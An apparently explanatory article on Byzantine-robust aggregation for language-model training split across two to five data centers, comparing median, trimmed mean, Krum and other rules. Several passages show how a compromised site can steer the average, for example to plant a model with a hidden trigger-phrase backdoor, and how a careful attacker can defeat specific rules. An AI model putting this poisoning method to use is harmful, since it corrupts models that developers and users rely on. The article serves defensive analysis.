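# Byzantine-robust aggregation when only a few training sites participate

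## What happens when two to five sites train one model and one of them is compromised?

Byzantine-robust aggregation is a family of methods for combining results from several computers so that a few faulty or hostile ones cannot control the outcome. Most research on it assumes that hundreds or thousands of phones, hospitals or rented machines each contribute a little to a shared machine-learning model, and that a small minority of them are malicious. AI companies now also train single models across several data centers, perhaps two to five. The methods rely on having many participants, so it matters how much protection they still provide with so few.

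### Gradients, outer gradients and the average

A neural network is defined by numbers called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. To train the model, a computer runs it on a batch of text, measures how wrong its predictions were (the loss), and calculates how fast the loss would change as each weight increased. The list of these rates is the gradient. Adjusting the weights slightly in the direction opposite the gradient lowers the loss, and a training run repeats this process many thousands of times.

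In data-parallel training, each copy of the model receives its own subset of the training data, updates its parameters and then synchronizes with the others (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025, *Distributed and Decentralised Training*). If the sites exchange gradients at every step, averaging them gives the exact gradient for the whole batch, because the batch loss is the mean of the losses on its equal parts. Three sites with a third of the batch each therefore take the same step as one machine with all of it. Replacing the average with a more cautious rule gives up this exactness.

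The trouble is traffic. Exchanging billions of numbers at every step strains a long-distance line. DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication) gets around this by letting each site train alone for a while. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, set out the formula. All n sites start from the same weights w. Each takes H ordinary training steps on its own data and ends at different weights, θᵢ for site i. It then sends the difference, and the system averages the differences:

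Δᵢ = w − θᵢ

Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

The vector Δᵢ is called the site's outer gradient because the system treats it as a gradient. An "outer" optimizer takes w and Δ and produces the new shared weights, from which every site starts again. If that optimizer simply subtracted Δ from w, the new weights would be the average of the sites' weights. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which carries forward part of the movement from previous rounds. Earlier DiLoCo work found that this gives much better models. Other papers, including *Understanding Stability of Outer Nesterov Momentum on Stochastic Pseudo-Gradients* (2026), call the same displacement a pseudo-gradient.

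Sending one message every H steps divides the total traffic by H. It also makes each message matter more, since a single vector now combines all of a data center's updates from, say, a hundred steps.

The word "update" covers both cases, a gradient at every step or an outer gradient every H steps. The function that turns the sites' updates into one is the aggregation rule, and the machine or service that runs it is the aggregator. In DiLoCo the rule is the mean above. (Decoupled DiLoCo, the newer system in the same paper, uses a weighted merge over whichever groups of machines report in time.)

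### How many sites real runs have

Companies split training runs across sites mainly because they cannot get enough electricity in one place. Kryś and colleagues put the power demand of the largest training runs in 2025 at well above 100 megawatts, about what 80,000 households use, and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. By November 2026, Google, Cisco and Marvell were targeting links between clusters in different regions, according to Shilov (2026) in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*.

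In all the published examples, the aggregation between sites combines only a few inputs. NVIDIA trained its 340-billion-parameter model Nemotron-4 across two data centers roughly 1,000 kilometers apart, in Chicago and in Ashburn, Virginia, with 1,536 GPUs in each. A signal's round trip took 21 milliseconds. The GPUs inside each data center first summed their gradients and divided the sum among themselves. The two data centers then combined their sums, so the long-distance step had only two inputs even though thousands of GPUs took part. Finally, each data center distributed the complete result to its own machines. The split run kept over 96% of the speed of a single-site run with the same number of GPUs.

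*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reported in April 2026 that Google DeepMind had trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four separate US regions. The links between them carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which ordinary connections between data centers can provide, and the run finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronization. In simulated runs across eight data centers, conventional data-parallel training needed 198 gigabits per second, while Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84.

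One company directed both of these runs, but independently run sites can also train a model together. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) joined three public supercomputers up to 7,400 kilometers apart, Snellius, LUMI and Frontier, each with its own administrators, job queue and security policy. Their model was tiny, at 0.6 billion parameters, and performed worse than one trained at a single site, with a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text) of 34.7 against 28.2. The system treats zero, one or several live sites as normal. In the run whose progress they plot, LUMI and Frontier trained together, then dropped out and left Snellius to continue alone, so a "three-site run" may have two participants in one round and one in the next.

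Less is public about frontier models. Kryś and colleagues report that GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 were each trained across several data centers, but that nobody outside the companies knows how far apart the centers are. They also distinguish distributed training, where a central entity coordinates distant pools of computers, from decentralized training, where volunteers contribute machines without a central coordinator. Robust aggregation has an obvious use among volunteers, who are strangers to one another, but its use among a company's own data centers is much less obvious.

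Some frontier models are still trained at a single site. Meta trained its Muse models on Prometheus, its cluster in New Albany, Ohio. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings, linked by miles of fiber and working as one machine. A campus under one administration counts as one site, however many buildings it has, so Prometheus has nothing to aggregate between sites.

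Some multi-site runs do not average updates. According to *PowerScale* (2026), industry deployments such as Microsoft's "AI superfactory" split the model between sites, so that each holds some of the weights. The sites depend on each other's intermediate results, and no site has another version of the same update to compare, so aggregation rules cannot be used. They apply where every site keeps a full copy of the model and sends a full update, as in the NVIDIA and DiLoCo runs.

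### One site can set the average to anything

A Byzantine participant may send anything, through malice or a fault, and nobody knows in advance which participant it is. The term comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. The definition is deliberately pessimistic and covers both a spy who has studied the aggregation rule and a rack of overheating chips that returns garbage.

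Two letters go with it. The number of participants is n, and f is the number of Byzantine participants among them that a rule is set to withstand. Nearly all the standard rules require an honest majority, meaning that f is less than half of n. For a handful of sites the condition bites quickly:

| Participants (n) | Largest f with an honest majority | Share of one participant in a plain average |
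|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 2 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 499 | 0.1% |

With two sites, there is no honest majority if either is compromised. The aggregator receives two conflicting updates and cannot determine from the updates alone which one to trust. NVIDIA's run had two sites. Four sites can tolerate no more compromised sites than three can.

The plain average tolerates no Byzantine participants at any n. Suppose site n is the bad one and its operator wants the average to equal some vector v. The site sends

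Δₙ = n·v − (Δ₁ + … + Δₙ₋₁)

and when the aggregator adds everything up and divides by n, the honest updates cancel and v remains. Take a single weight and three sites. The honest sites send 0.9 and 1.1, and the attacker would like the average to be −5. Three times −5 is −15, less the honest total of 2 makes −17, and the mean of 0.9, 1.1 and −17 is indeed −5.

To make the average exactly v, the attacker must know the honest updates. A compromised site that receives the others' updates as part of the exchange can wait for them before sending its own. A site that can't see the other updates can still send n·v. The average then misses v by at most the sum of the honest updates divided by n, which is small compared with v if v is large.

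An attacker who can set the average to any vector v could send enormous numbers and wreck the run, but the engineers would notice within minutes and restore a saved copy. A patient attacker would do better to prepare their own weights w*, such as a version of the current model w with a hidden behavior that a secret phrase triggers, and choose v = w − w*. If the outer optimizer just subtracts the average, the shared model becomes w* in one round. Momentum makes v harder to calculate, but the attacker can still do it because the outer step is a linear formula whose constants the site operator probably knows.

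Momentum also prolongs the damage. Palanciyan and colleagues use the usual DiLoCo settings, an outer learning rate of 0.7 and a momentum of 0.9. Under their formula, one bad average v moves the weights by 0.7 × 1.9 = 1.33 times v in its own round. Momentum keeps moving the weights in the same direction in later rounds, and the total movement approaches 0.7 / (1 − 0.9) = 7 times v unless honest updates pull the model back.

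Weighting updates can give one site more influence than an equal share. The three-supercomputer system multiplies each update by the site's share of the tokens (the units of text a model reads) in that round. Frontier was far faster than the others and completed 1,181 of 2,045 data blocks, or 58%, so a compromised Frontier would hold a majority of the weight despite being only one of three sites. Each site also reports its own token count with its update, so a dishonest site could inflate its share unless the server checks the count against its record of which site took which data.

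That system does reject updates based on an old model. Each update carries the number of the merge round it started from, and the server checks this number so that a restarted job cannot spoil the average by accident. The check does not stop a hostile site, which could put the right number on a malicious update.

### An attacker on the link and an attacker inside a site

So far the bad update has come from a compromised site, but an honest site's update could also be altered in transit. An aggregator with no other protection can't distinguish the two cases, and they require different defenses.

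A link attacker operates on the line between sites. Long-distance lines pass through a lot of equipment outside the data centers, and Kryś and colleagues note that companies could use the unused "dark" fiber already laid across the United States. Someone with access to that equipment could intercept an honest update and substitute another. On an unprotected network, a link attacker near the aggregator could rewrite every site's update at once. The number of honest sites would then not matter, because none of their updates would arrive intact. The attacker could also leave the updates alone and alter the merged weights after aggregation, as they travel back to the sites.

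A site attacker controls the machines that compute the update. The attacker might be an administrator working for a competitor or a foreign state, an intruder with stolen credentials, or malicious code in a software package that the site installed. The update arrives through the usual channel, in the right format and at the right time, and only its content is wrong. A hardware fault that silently corrupts results also belongs in this category, though it is unintentional.

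Authentication defends against the link attacker. In the simplest form, the site and the aggregator share a secret key, which is a long random number. Before sending an update, the site feeds the key and the message into a fixed mathematical function, which returns a short tag that the site sends with the message. The aggregator repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. If anyone has changed even one bit, the tags will not match and the aggregator rejects the message. Without the key, nobody can produce a valid tag for a different message in any realistic amount of time. A digital signature gives the same protection using a private key that only the site holds and a public key that anyone can use to check the signature. The message should also include a round number so that the aggregator can detect a genuine update that an attacker has recorded and sent again later. The overhead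 is negligible for a training run, since a common kind of tag takes up 32 bytes and each set of weights in the three-supercomputer run took up 1.32 gibibytes.

Authentication does not stop an attacker who controls a site, because the attacker holds the site's key and can sign a poisoned update with it. Robust aggregation rules are designed for this case. They use the content of the updates to limit the effect of any one update, regardless of who signed it. Neither defense stops an attacker who takes over the aggregator, because that attacker can ignore the rule.

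### One bad site in three, one bad client in a thousand

The gap between 33% and 0.1% matters partly because one participant among n must shift its own update n times as far as it wants to move a plain average. In the single-weight example, suppose the honest value is about 1.0 and an attacker wants an average of 0.8. If the other 999 of 1,000 clients send 1.0, the attacker must send −199, which even a crude filter would catch. If the other two of three sites send 0.9 and 1.1, the attacker need only send 0.4. That is a bit low, but two honest data centers training on different text might well differ by as much on some weight.

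With so few sites, the aggregator also has little to compare each update against. It can estimate where honest values cluster and how widely they scatter from a thousand updates, but two honest updates give it only the distance between them. If the attacker places a third update close to one of them, the other honest update becomes the outlier, and a rule that drops outliers will drop it. Wrongly dropping one of three sites also wastes a third of the computing in a very expensive run, compared with a thousandth when dropping one client in a thousand.

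Anyone can enroll a phone in a public training scheme, or perhaps hundreds of them, whereas a company chooses, staffs and guards its own data centers. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three sites independently has a 1% chance of being compromised during a run. The chance that at least one is compromised is then about 3%, and the chance that two or more are is about 0.03%. With those numbers, a rule that could handle one bad site in three would cover nearly all the runs in which any site is compromised.

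The assumption that sites are compromised independently is weak. Data centers that belong to one company tend to run the same software, accept the same administrators' passwords and install the same updates on the same day. An attacker who gets into one of them through these shared weaknesses probably gets into the rest, taking f directly from 0 to 3. Three supercomputers under separate administrations fit the assumption better, but they also run a common training program, and an attacker who tampered with that program would reach every site that installed it.

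## How do the standard robust rules work, and which can run with so few sites?

A robust aggregation rule must prevent any single site from controlling the result. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that one Byzantine participant can control any weighted sum of the updates with fixed nonzero weights, even if the weights are unequal. Robust rules instead sort the values, compare the distances between updates, or cap each update's influence. Most also require the operator to choose f in advance.

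A model with two weights is enough to show how the rules behave. Sites 1 and 2 are honest and send (1.0, 2.0) and (1.2, 1.8), so a perfect rule would return their average, (1.1, 1.9). Site 3 is compromised and sends (−50, 90). The plain average of all three is (−15.9, 31.3), which has the wrong sign on the first weight and is about 16 times too large on the second.

### The median and the trimmed mean

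The simplest defense handles each weight separately. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyzed two rules of this kind. For each weight, the coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the n values that the sites sent. In the example, the sorted values are −50, 1.0 and 1.2 for the first weight and 1.8, 2.0 and 90 for the second, so the median is (1.0, 2.0). It would be the same if site 3 had sent (−5,000, 9,000).

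The median of an even number of values is usually defined as the average of the middle two. With two sites, the median is therefore the average of both values, and a bad site can set it to anything.

The trimmed mean sorts the values for each weight, drops the f largest and the f smallest, and averages the rest:

trimmed mean = (sum of the values ranked f + 1 to n − f) / (n − 2f)

With f = 1 and two sites, the trimmed mean drops both values and has nothing left to average. With three sites, one value remains, which is the median. With four sites, two remain, and their average is also the median. The trimmed mean first differs from the median at five sites, where it averages the middle three values.

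Both rules need an honest majority. Yin and colleagues also worked out how accurately they learn when every site draws its data independently from the same source. If each site holds N examples and a share α of the sites is bad, the error of the trimmed mean is of the order of

α/√N + 1/√(nN)

for bowl-shaped (strongly convex) losses, and the median adds a term of order 1/N. These formulas leave out constant factors and logarithms. They show how the error shrinks as the data grow, but substituting n = 3 gives no usable number.

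### Krum

Krum compares whole updates and returns one of them unchanged. Blanchard and colleagues first considered choosing the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. That tolerates one bad participant but not two. One of them can send something enormous, which drags the center of all the updates far away, and the other can send a vector at that center and win. Krum avoids this by ignoring the most distant updates. Each site i gets a score,

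s(i) = sum of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 updates xⱼ closest to xᵢ

and the rule returns the update with the lowest score. If several sites tie, the one with the smallest identification number wins.

It works when the example includes two more honest sites, with updates (0.9, 2.1) and (1.1, 1.9). With n = 5 and f = 1, each score covers the two nearest neighbors.

| Site | Update | Squared distances to the two nearest | Score |
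|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 2.0) | 0.02 and 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 2 | (1.2, 1.8) | 0.02 and 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 3 (bad) | (−50, 90) | 10,317 and 10,345 | 20,662 |
| 4 | (0.9, 2.1) | 0.02 and 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 5 | (1.1, 1.9) | 0.02 and 0.02 | 0.04 |

Sites 1 and 5 tie, so Krum returns site 1's update, (1.0, 2.0). The trimmed mean happens to give the same answer. For the first weight it drops −50 and 1.2 and averages 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. For the second it drops 1.8 and 90 and averages 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. The median is also (1.0, 2.0). All three results are close to the average of the four honest updates, (1.05, 1.95).

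Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, or n ≥ 2f + 3, which means at least five sites for f = 1. It also limits the noise. The proof assumes that honest sites send independent, unbiased estimates of one true gradient, and that the standard deviation of an estimate, multiplied by a factor η, is less than the length of that gradient. The factor is

η = √( 2 · ( n − f + ( f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) ) )

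For five sites and f = 1 this is √18, or about 4.2, so the noise in one site's gradient must stay below about 24% of the gradient's length. If it does, Krum's output provably points, on average, in roughly the right direction. A data center can meet this condition more easily than a phone because it averages over far more examples at each step.

With four sites, the denominator n − 2f − 2 is zero, so the guarantee no longer holds. Each update's score then depends only on its distance to its nearest neighbor, so the two closest updates always tie, and the rule chooses between them by site number.

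With three sites, the score covers no neighbors, so every site scores zero and the rule selects site 1 every round, even if it is compromised. In that case the rule is worse than a plain average, because the attacker doesn't have to multiply the desired update by three, as it would under averaging.

A later version of Krum removes this defect. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) proved a guarantee for a slightly adapted Krum that holds whenever f < n/2. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, explain that the adapted score leaves out the f most distant updates, whereas the original left out f + 1. With three sites, each update then has one neighbor, and the rule returns one of the two updates closest to each other. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, also use the adapted score and describe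 it as equivalent to the original, but the 2017 definition has one neighbor fewer. The difference would go unnoticed with a hundred participants, but an operator with only three should check which version the software implements.

MultiKrum averages the m lowest-scoring updates instead of returning just one. In the five-site example with m = 4, it returns the average of the four honest updates, (1.05, 1.95). The guarantee in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* also covers MultiKrum for any m up to n − f. Bareilles and colleagues later bounded MultiKrum's error in terms of the variance of the honest updates. They also list many studies that prefer it to Krum.

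Minimum diameter averaging is also practical with few sites. It examines every possible group of n − f updates, finds the one with the smallest diameter (the distance between its two most distant members), and returns that group's average. Blanchard and colleagues had rejected this way of choosing a group because it required too much computation. The number of groups grows very quickly when n is large, but with f = 1, three sites have only three groups to check and five sites have five. In the three-site example, the closest pair is the honest pair, so the rule returns their average, (1.1, 1.9).

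### The geometric median

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

the y that minimizes ‖y − x₁‖ + ‖y − x₂‖ + … + ‖y − xₙ‖

Minimizing the squared distances would give the plain average. Without the squares, a distant update pulls the result no harder than a near one. The formula doesn't contain f, so the operator doesn't have to guess how many sites are bad, but a majority must still be honest. Partly for that reason, *RoPoLL* (2026) uses this rule to combine scores from panels of five or fewer language models acting as judges. Those scores are far simpler than a training update, so this is a precedent for using the rule with small n, but not with such large vectors.

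*RoPoLL* also points out that the coordinate-wise median can miss a bad vector whose values are each plausible but whose combination is implausible. The geometric median takes the combination into account because it measures the distance between whole vectors.

With two sites, every point on the line segment between the updates has the same total distance to them, so the geometric median isn't unique. With three, plane geometry is enough to find it, because three points always lie in one plane, even when the vectors have billions of entries. If one corner of their triangle has an angle of 120 degrees or more, that corner is the geometric median. Otherwise, it is the point inside the triangle from which the three corners appear 120 degrees apart. In the example, the angle at site 1's update is about 165 degrees, so the result is again (1.0, 2.0). With more than three sites, finding the geometric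 median generally requires a numerical search.

### Bulyan, clipping, mixing and bucketing

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault proposed Bulyan in 2018 as a safeguard on top of another rule, usually Krum. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) describes a version that runs Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f − 2 updates, calculates their coordinate-wise median, and averages the n − 4f − 2 updates closest to that median. The paper gives the condition n ≥ 4f + 3, so tolerating one bad site (f = 1) requires seven sites in total. This version cannot run with five sites, because the first stage would select only one update and the number to average in the second would be negative.

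Centered clipping, by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, starts from a reference vector v, normally the result of the previous round. It shortens any update that lies further than a chosen radius τ from v, and then averages:

new v = v + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ / ‖xᵢ − v‖)

Suppose in the three-site example that v is (1.1, 1.9) and τ is 1. The two honest updates are within τ of v, so the rule leaves them unchanged, and their deviations from v cancel. The bad update is about 102 units away. The rule shortens its deviation to length 1 and adds a third of that to v, which gives (0.93, 2.19). No single update can move v by more than τ/n, which is τ/3 with three sites.

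The formula also works with two sites. It compares each update with the past and not only with the other site, so a bad site can still shift the result by at most half the radius in each round. However, there is no guarantee with two sites that the result is close to the honest update. The theorem covers bad shares δ of up to 0.1, so its guarantee requires at least nine honest sites for one bad site. After l repetitions, the bound on the squared error contains the factor (9.7δ)ˡ. This factor shrinks slowly at δ = 0.1, but with one bad site in five it is 1.94ˡ and grows with every repetition, which makes the bound useless.

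Centered clipping may work better in practice than its proof guarantees. Karimireddy and colleagues trained an image classifier with 25 workers, of which 5 were bad in most of the attacks and 11 in one. Centered clipping did best in almost every test. Five bad workers in 25 is the same share as one bad site in five, but that leaves 20 honest workers rather than four.

Nearest-neighbor mixing is a step applied before another rule, such as the median or Krum. Allouah and colleagues replace each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, including itself. In the three-site example, the two honest updates are each other's nearest neighbor, so both become (1.1, 1.9). The bad update is averaged with site 1's and becomes (−24.5, 46). The median of the three results is (1.1, 1.9), which is exactly the average of the honest updates.

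Mixing made a large difference in experiments with 17 workers, 4 of them bad, on handwritten digits divided very unevenly among the workers. Under the worst of five attacks, accuracy rose from 27% to 79% for the trimmed mean and from 10% to 70% for Krum, compared with 98% for training without attackers. The proof is less encouraging for small groups. It adds one to the underlying rule's error constant and multiplies the sum by up to 8f/(n − f). With one bad site, that factor is 4 at three sites and 2 at five, and it falls below 1 only when there are more than nine participants for each bad one.

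Bucketing also runs before another rule. It shuffles the updates at random, puts them into groups of size s, and passes on the average of each group. This reduces the differences between honest updates, but one bad update corrupts the average of its bucket. If one of five updates is bad, grouping them in pairs makes three buckets (two pairs and a single), and the bad share rises from 1/5 to 1/3. Allouah and colleagues give n/(2f), rounded down, as the largest safe bucket size. This rules out pairs at three sites. It appears to allow them at four, but one of the two buckets would then be bad, leaving the next rule without an honest majority. Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues (2024) raise the same objection in *FedSECA* for collaborations among a few institutions, where every bucket may contain a malicious update.

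### The rules at two, three, four and five sites

The table sets f = 1 throughout. "Guarantee" means that the published condition for the rule is met.

| Rule | Condition | 2 sites | 3 sites | 4 sites | 5 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | f < n/2 | Plain average | Guarantee | Guarantee | Guarantee |
| Trimmed mean | f < n/2 | No values left | Same as median | Same as median | Guarantee; average of middle three |
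| Geometric median | f < n/2 | No unique answer | Guarantee | Guarantee | Guarantee |
| Krum (2017) | n ≥ 2f + 3 | Undefined | Always site 1 | Runs, no guarantee | Guarantee |
| Krum (adapted) | f < n/2 | Arbitrary choice | Guarantee | Guarantee | Guarantee |
| Bulyan | n ≥ 4f + 3 | Cannot run | Cannot run | Cannot run | Cannot run |
| Centered clipping | f ≤ n/10 | Runs, no guarantee | Runs, no guarantee | Runs, no guarantee | Runs, no guarantee |
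| Nearest-neighbor mixing | f < n/2 | Changes nothing | No proven gain | No proven gain | No proven gain |
| Bucketing in pairs | s ≤ n/(2f) | Not allowed | Not allowed | 1 of 2 buckets bad | 1 of 3 buckets bad |

The relevant column can change during a run. In the three-supercomputer experiment, sites dropped out and returned, so a median that was safe with three sites would have become a plain average whenever only two reported. Blanchard and colleagues have the aggregator treat a missing update as a vector of zeros. This keeps n at three, but the zero vector then counts as the one fault the rule can tolerate.

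These rules also give every site equal weight, so a site that processed 58% of the data counts no more in a median than one that processed 5%.

### What the guarantee promises

Meeting the condition on n and f only means that some bound exists. To compare rules, Allouah and colleagues introduced a common measure called (f, κ)-robustness. Let F be the rule, S any set of n − f updates, and x̄ the average of the updates in S. The rule is (f, κ)-robust if, for every possible input and every such S,

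‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over the updates in S)

If S is the set of honest sites, the left side is the squared distance between the rule's output and the average of the honest updates, and the right side is κ times the variance of those updates. The inequality has to hold for every S because the honest sites are unknown. If r is the typical distance of an honest update from the honest average (the square root of the variance), the output lies within √κ · r of that average. With κ = 4, the error is at most 2r. When the honest updates are identical, r is zero and the rule must return that shared update.

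The guarantee therefore allows a large error when honest sites differ a lot, and it doesn't require the rule to identify the bad site.

A small κ matters because it limits how far training can get. Allouah and colleagues consider plain gradient descent on a loss whose slope changes at a rate of at most L, with honest gradients whose variance never exceeds G². After T steps, the model that the procedure selects satisfies

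‖gradient of the honest loss‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L · (starting loss − lowest possible loss) / T

The last term shrinks toward zero as T grows, but the first remains, so an attacker can keep training from reaching a point where the honest loss is flat, leaving an error proportional to κ. A similar theorem covers gradients from random batches when each worker also applies momentum. Neither theorem covers outer gradients, which combine many local steps.

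Their formulas give these constants for one bad site:

| Rule | Formula for κ | 3 sites | 5 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 12 | 2.7 |
| Krum (adapted) | 6 · (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 12 | 8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4 · (1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 16 | 7.1 |
| Geometric median | 4 · (1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 16 | 7.1 |
| Lower limit for any rule | f/(n − 2f) | 1 | 0.33 |

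The formulas give safe upper limits on κ, not its true values, and were built to show how κ behaves as n grows. With three sites, the trimmed mean and the median are the same rule, yet one gets 12 and the other 16. If κ really were 16, the error could be four times the honest spread, which is poor protection. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) still repeats the trimmed-mean formula unchanged.

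Bareilles and colleagues define κ* as the smallest constant for which the inequality holds and show that several of the earlier values are loose. For adapted Krum, they lower the upper limit only slightly, from 12 to 11.7 at three sites and from 8 to 7.8 at five. For MultiKrum with m = n − f, their formulas place κ* between 1.3 and 4.4 at five sites. They leave finding κ* for the medians and the trimmed mean as an open problem. This may be hard in general, but with one bad site and so few participants, the calculation takes only a few lines.

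With three sites and a single weight, the median is the middle of the three values, so it can't lie outside the two honest ones, whatever the bad site sends. The honest average is halfway between those two, so the error is at most half the gap between them, which is exactly r. Hence κ* is at most 1, and the lower limit in the table shows that it can't be less. Allouah and colleagues proved that a bound for each weight separately carries over to the whole vector, so the result also holds for a model with billions of weights. The worked example reaches this worst case, because the median (1.0, 2.0) is exactly as far from the honest average as each honest update is.

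The geometric median does equally well at three sites. It always lies either at an honest update or at a point from which the two honest updates appear at least 120 degrees apart. All such points are within r of the midpoint between the two honest updates.

With the trimmed mean at five sites, the output rises or falls with the bad value, so the attacker does best by sending an extreme one. The rule drops that value and the honest value at the opposite end, then averages the other three. If the dropped honest value lies a distance t from the honest average, the remaining three average t/3 from it on the other side, so the squared error is t²/9. The honest variance is at least t²/3, so the worst-case ratio of squared error to variance is 1/3. This is again the lowest possible for any rule, and an eighth of the published 2.7.

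Against one attacker, the median's worst-case constant κ* doubles from 1/2 at four sites, where the median averages the two middle values, to 1 at five. If the four honest values at five sites are −1, −1, 1 and 1, their average is 0 and their variance is 1. A large bad value then makes the median 1, so κ* is at least 1, and no other arrangement is worse.

A fifth site makes it possible to withstand a second attacker. A trimmed mean set to f = 1 still fails if two of the five sites are bad, because both can send huge values and it removes only one of them. The median withstands two attackers without any change of setting, with a κ* of 2. For example, if the honest values are −1, −1 and 2, the attackers can make the median 2, and the squared error of 4 is twice the variance. Krum in its 2017 form would need seven sites for f = 2. An operator with five sites therefore has to choose between a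 tighter bound against one attacker and some protection against two.

The exact constants also separate the rules at three sites, where the published ones suggest that Krum is slightly better than the median. Return to the single weight for which the honest sites send 0.9 and 1.1, so that the average is 1.0 and r is 0.1. The attacker controls site 1 and sends 0.71, just close enough to 0.9 that these two values are now the closest pair:

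- The median returns 0.9, an error of 0.1.
- Minimum diameter averaging returns the average of the closest pair, 0.805, an error of nearly 0.2. So does MultiKrum with m = 2, and so does a median after nearest-neighbor mixing.
- Adapted Krum finds a tie between 0.71 and 0.9. If it decides ties by site number, it returns 0.71, an error of nearly 0.3.

The corresponding values of κ* are 1, 4 and 9. Against the crude update (−50, 90), MultiKrum, minimum diameter averaging and mixing all recover the honest average exactly, while the median misses it by r. Against this more careful attacker, they miss it by twice as much as the median does. An operator with three sites who is more worried about sabotage than broken hardware is better off with the median.

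## What is the best guarantee any rule can give?

With three sites and one attacker, the median can be as far from the honest average as each honest update is. No other rule can guarantee a smaller error, and with only two sites no rule can guarantee any limit on it. The proofs apply to every rule because they depend only on which situations the aggregator can tell apart.

### Two sites that disagree

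Suppose that site A sends 0.4 for some weight, site B sends 1.0, and one of them may be compromised. There are two possibilities:

- Site A is the honest one, and the correct value is 0.4.
- Site B is the honest one, and the correct value is 1.0.

The aggregator calculates its output from the two numbers it receives, 0.4 from A and 1.0 from B, so the output is the same whichever site is honest. If it outputs one site's number and the other site is honest, the error is 0.6. The midpoint, 0.7, is off by 0.3 in both cases, and any other output has a larger error in one of them. The attacker chooses how far apart the two numbers are, so the error has no limit.

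Choosing a site by coin toss doesn't help, because the expected error is still at least half the gap in one of the two cases. Records of earlier rounds don't help either if the compromised site has always behaved like an honest site with different data. The aggregator needs evidence from outside the updates, such as a clean dataset of its own.

The (f, κ) inequality from the previous section leads to the same conclusion. With n = 2 and f = 1, each set of n − f updates contains only one update, so its variance is zero. The rule's output must therefore equal both x₁ and x₂, which is impossible unless x₁ = x₂.

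With two sites, the aggregator can at least detect that something is wrong. It could stop the run whenever the two updates differ by more than some threshold. But honest sites that train on different text never produce exactly the same update, so the threshold has to allow some difference, and an attacker can stay within it. The attacker can also exceed the threshold on purpose to halt the run.

The same swap works whenever f is at least n/2. If the sites are split into two groups of at most f members each, and one group sends 0.4 while the other sends 1.0, either group could be the compromised one. This covers two bad sites in four, and two in three, where one group has a single member. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) states the result for training as a whole. If f ≥ n/2, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee a model within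 any fixed distance of the best one for the honest sites' data.

### An honest site with unusual data

An honest majority limits the error but doesn't remove it. Suppose three sites send 0, 0 and 1 for one weight, with f = 1. The two zeros could be the honest updates, and they agree, so a rule with any finite κ must return 0.

But the honest pair could also be one of the zeros and the 1, with the attacker copying the zero. The honest average is then 0.5. The rule's error is 0.5, and each honest update is also 0.5 from the average, so κ is at least 1. The attacker cancels the other honest site's influence by duplicating an honest update, without sending anything suspicious.

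With four sites sending 0, 0, 0 and 1, the same calculation gives κ ≥ 1/2, and with five sites it gives κ ≥ 1/3. In general, κ ≥ f/(n − 2f), which is the lower limit in the earlier table of constants.

### The limit on training

The error in these examples exists because honest sites send different updates. To turn it into a limit on training, one needs a measure of how much their data differ. Let gᵢ be the gradient of honest site i over all its data, and ḡ the average of the honest gradients. The sites satisfy (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity if, for every setting of the weights,

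average of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² over the honest sites ≤ G² + B² · ‖ḡ‖²

At the weights that minimize the honest sites' average loss, ḡ is zero, so G limits how much their gradients can differ there. B allows for differences that grow with the overall gradient. For example, two sites' losses may be lowest at the same value of a weight, but one may rise much more steeply on either side of it.

Some of the researchers behind nearest-neighbor mixing used this measure to find a limit for every possible training algorithm. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, proved that an algorithm can guarantee an error of at most ε only if

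f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

and

ε ≥ (1/8μ) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

The error is the average honest loss of the returned model minus the minimum of this loss, and μ is the loss's smallest curvature in any direction. The first condition lowers the breakdown point, the share of bad sites at which the error becomes unbounded, from 1/2 to 1/(2 + B²).

A simple version of their proof, with three sites and a single weight w, shows where the first condition comes from. Site 1 has the loss ½w², which is lowest at 0. Site 3 reports the loss ½(w − z)², which is lowest at a distant value z. Site 2's data contain nothing relevant to this weight, so its loss is flat. The best value is 0 if site 3 is compromised and z if site 1 is. Site 2's loss does not distinguish these cases, so this is the two-site problem again, and z can be as large as the attacker likes.

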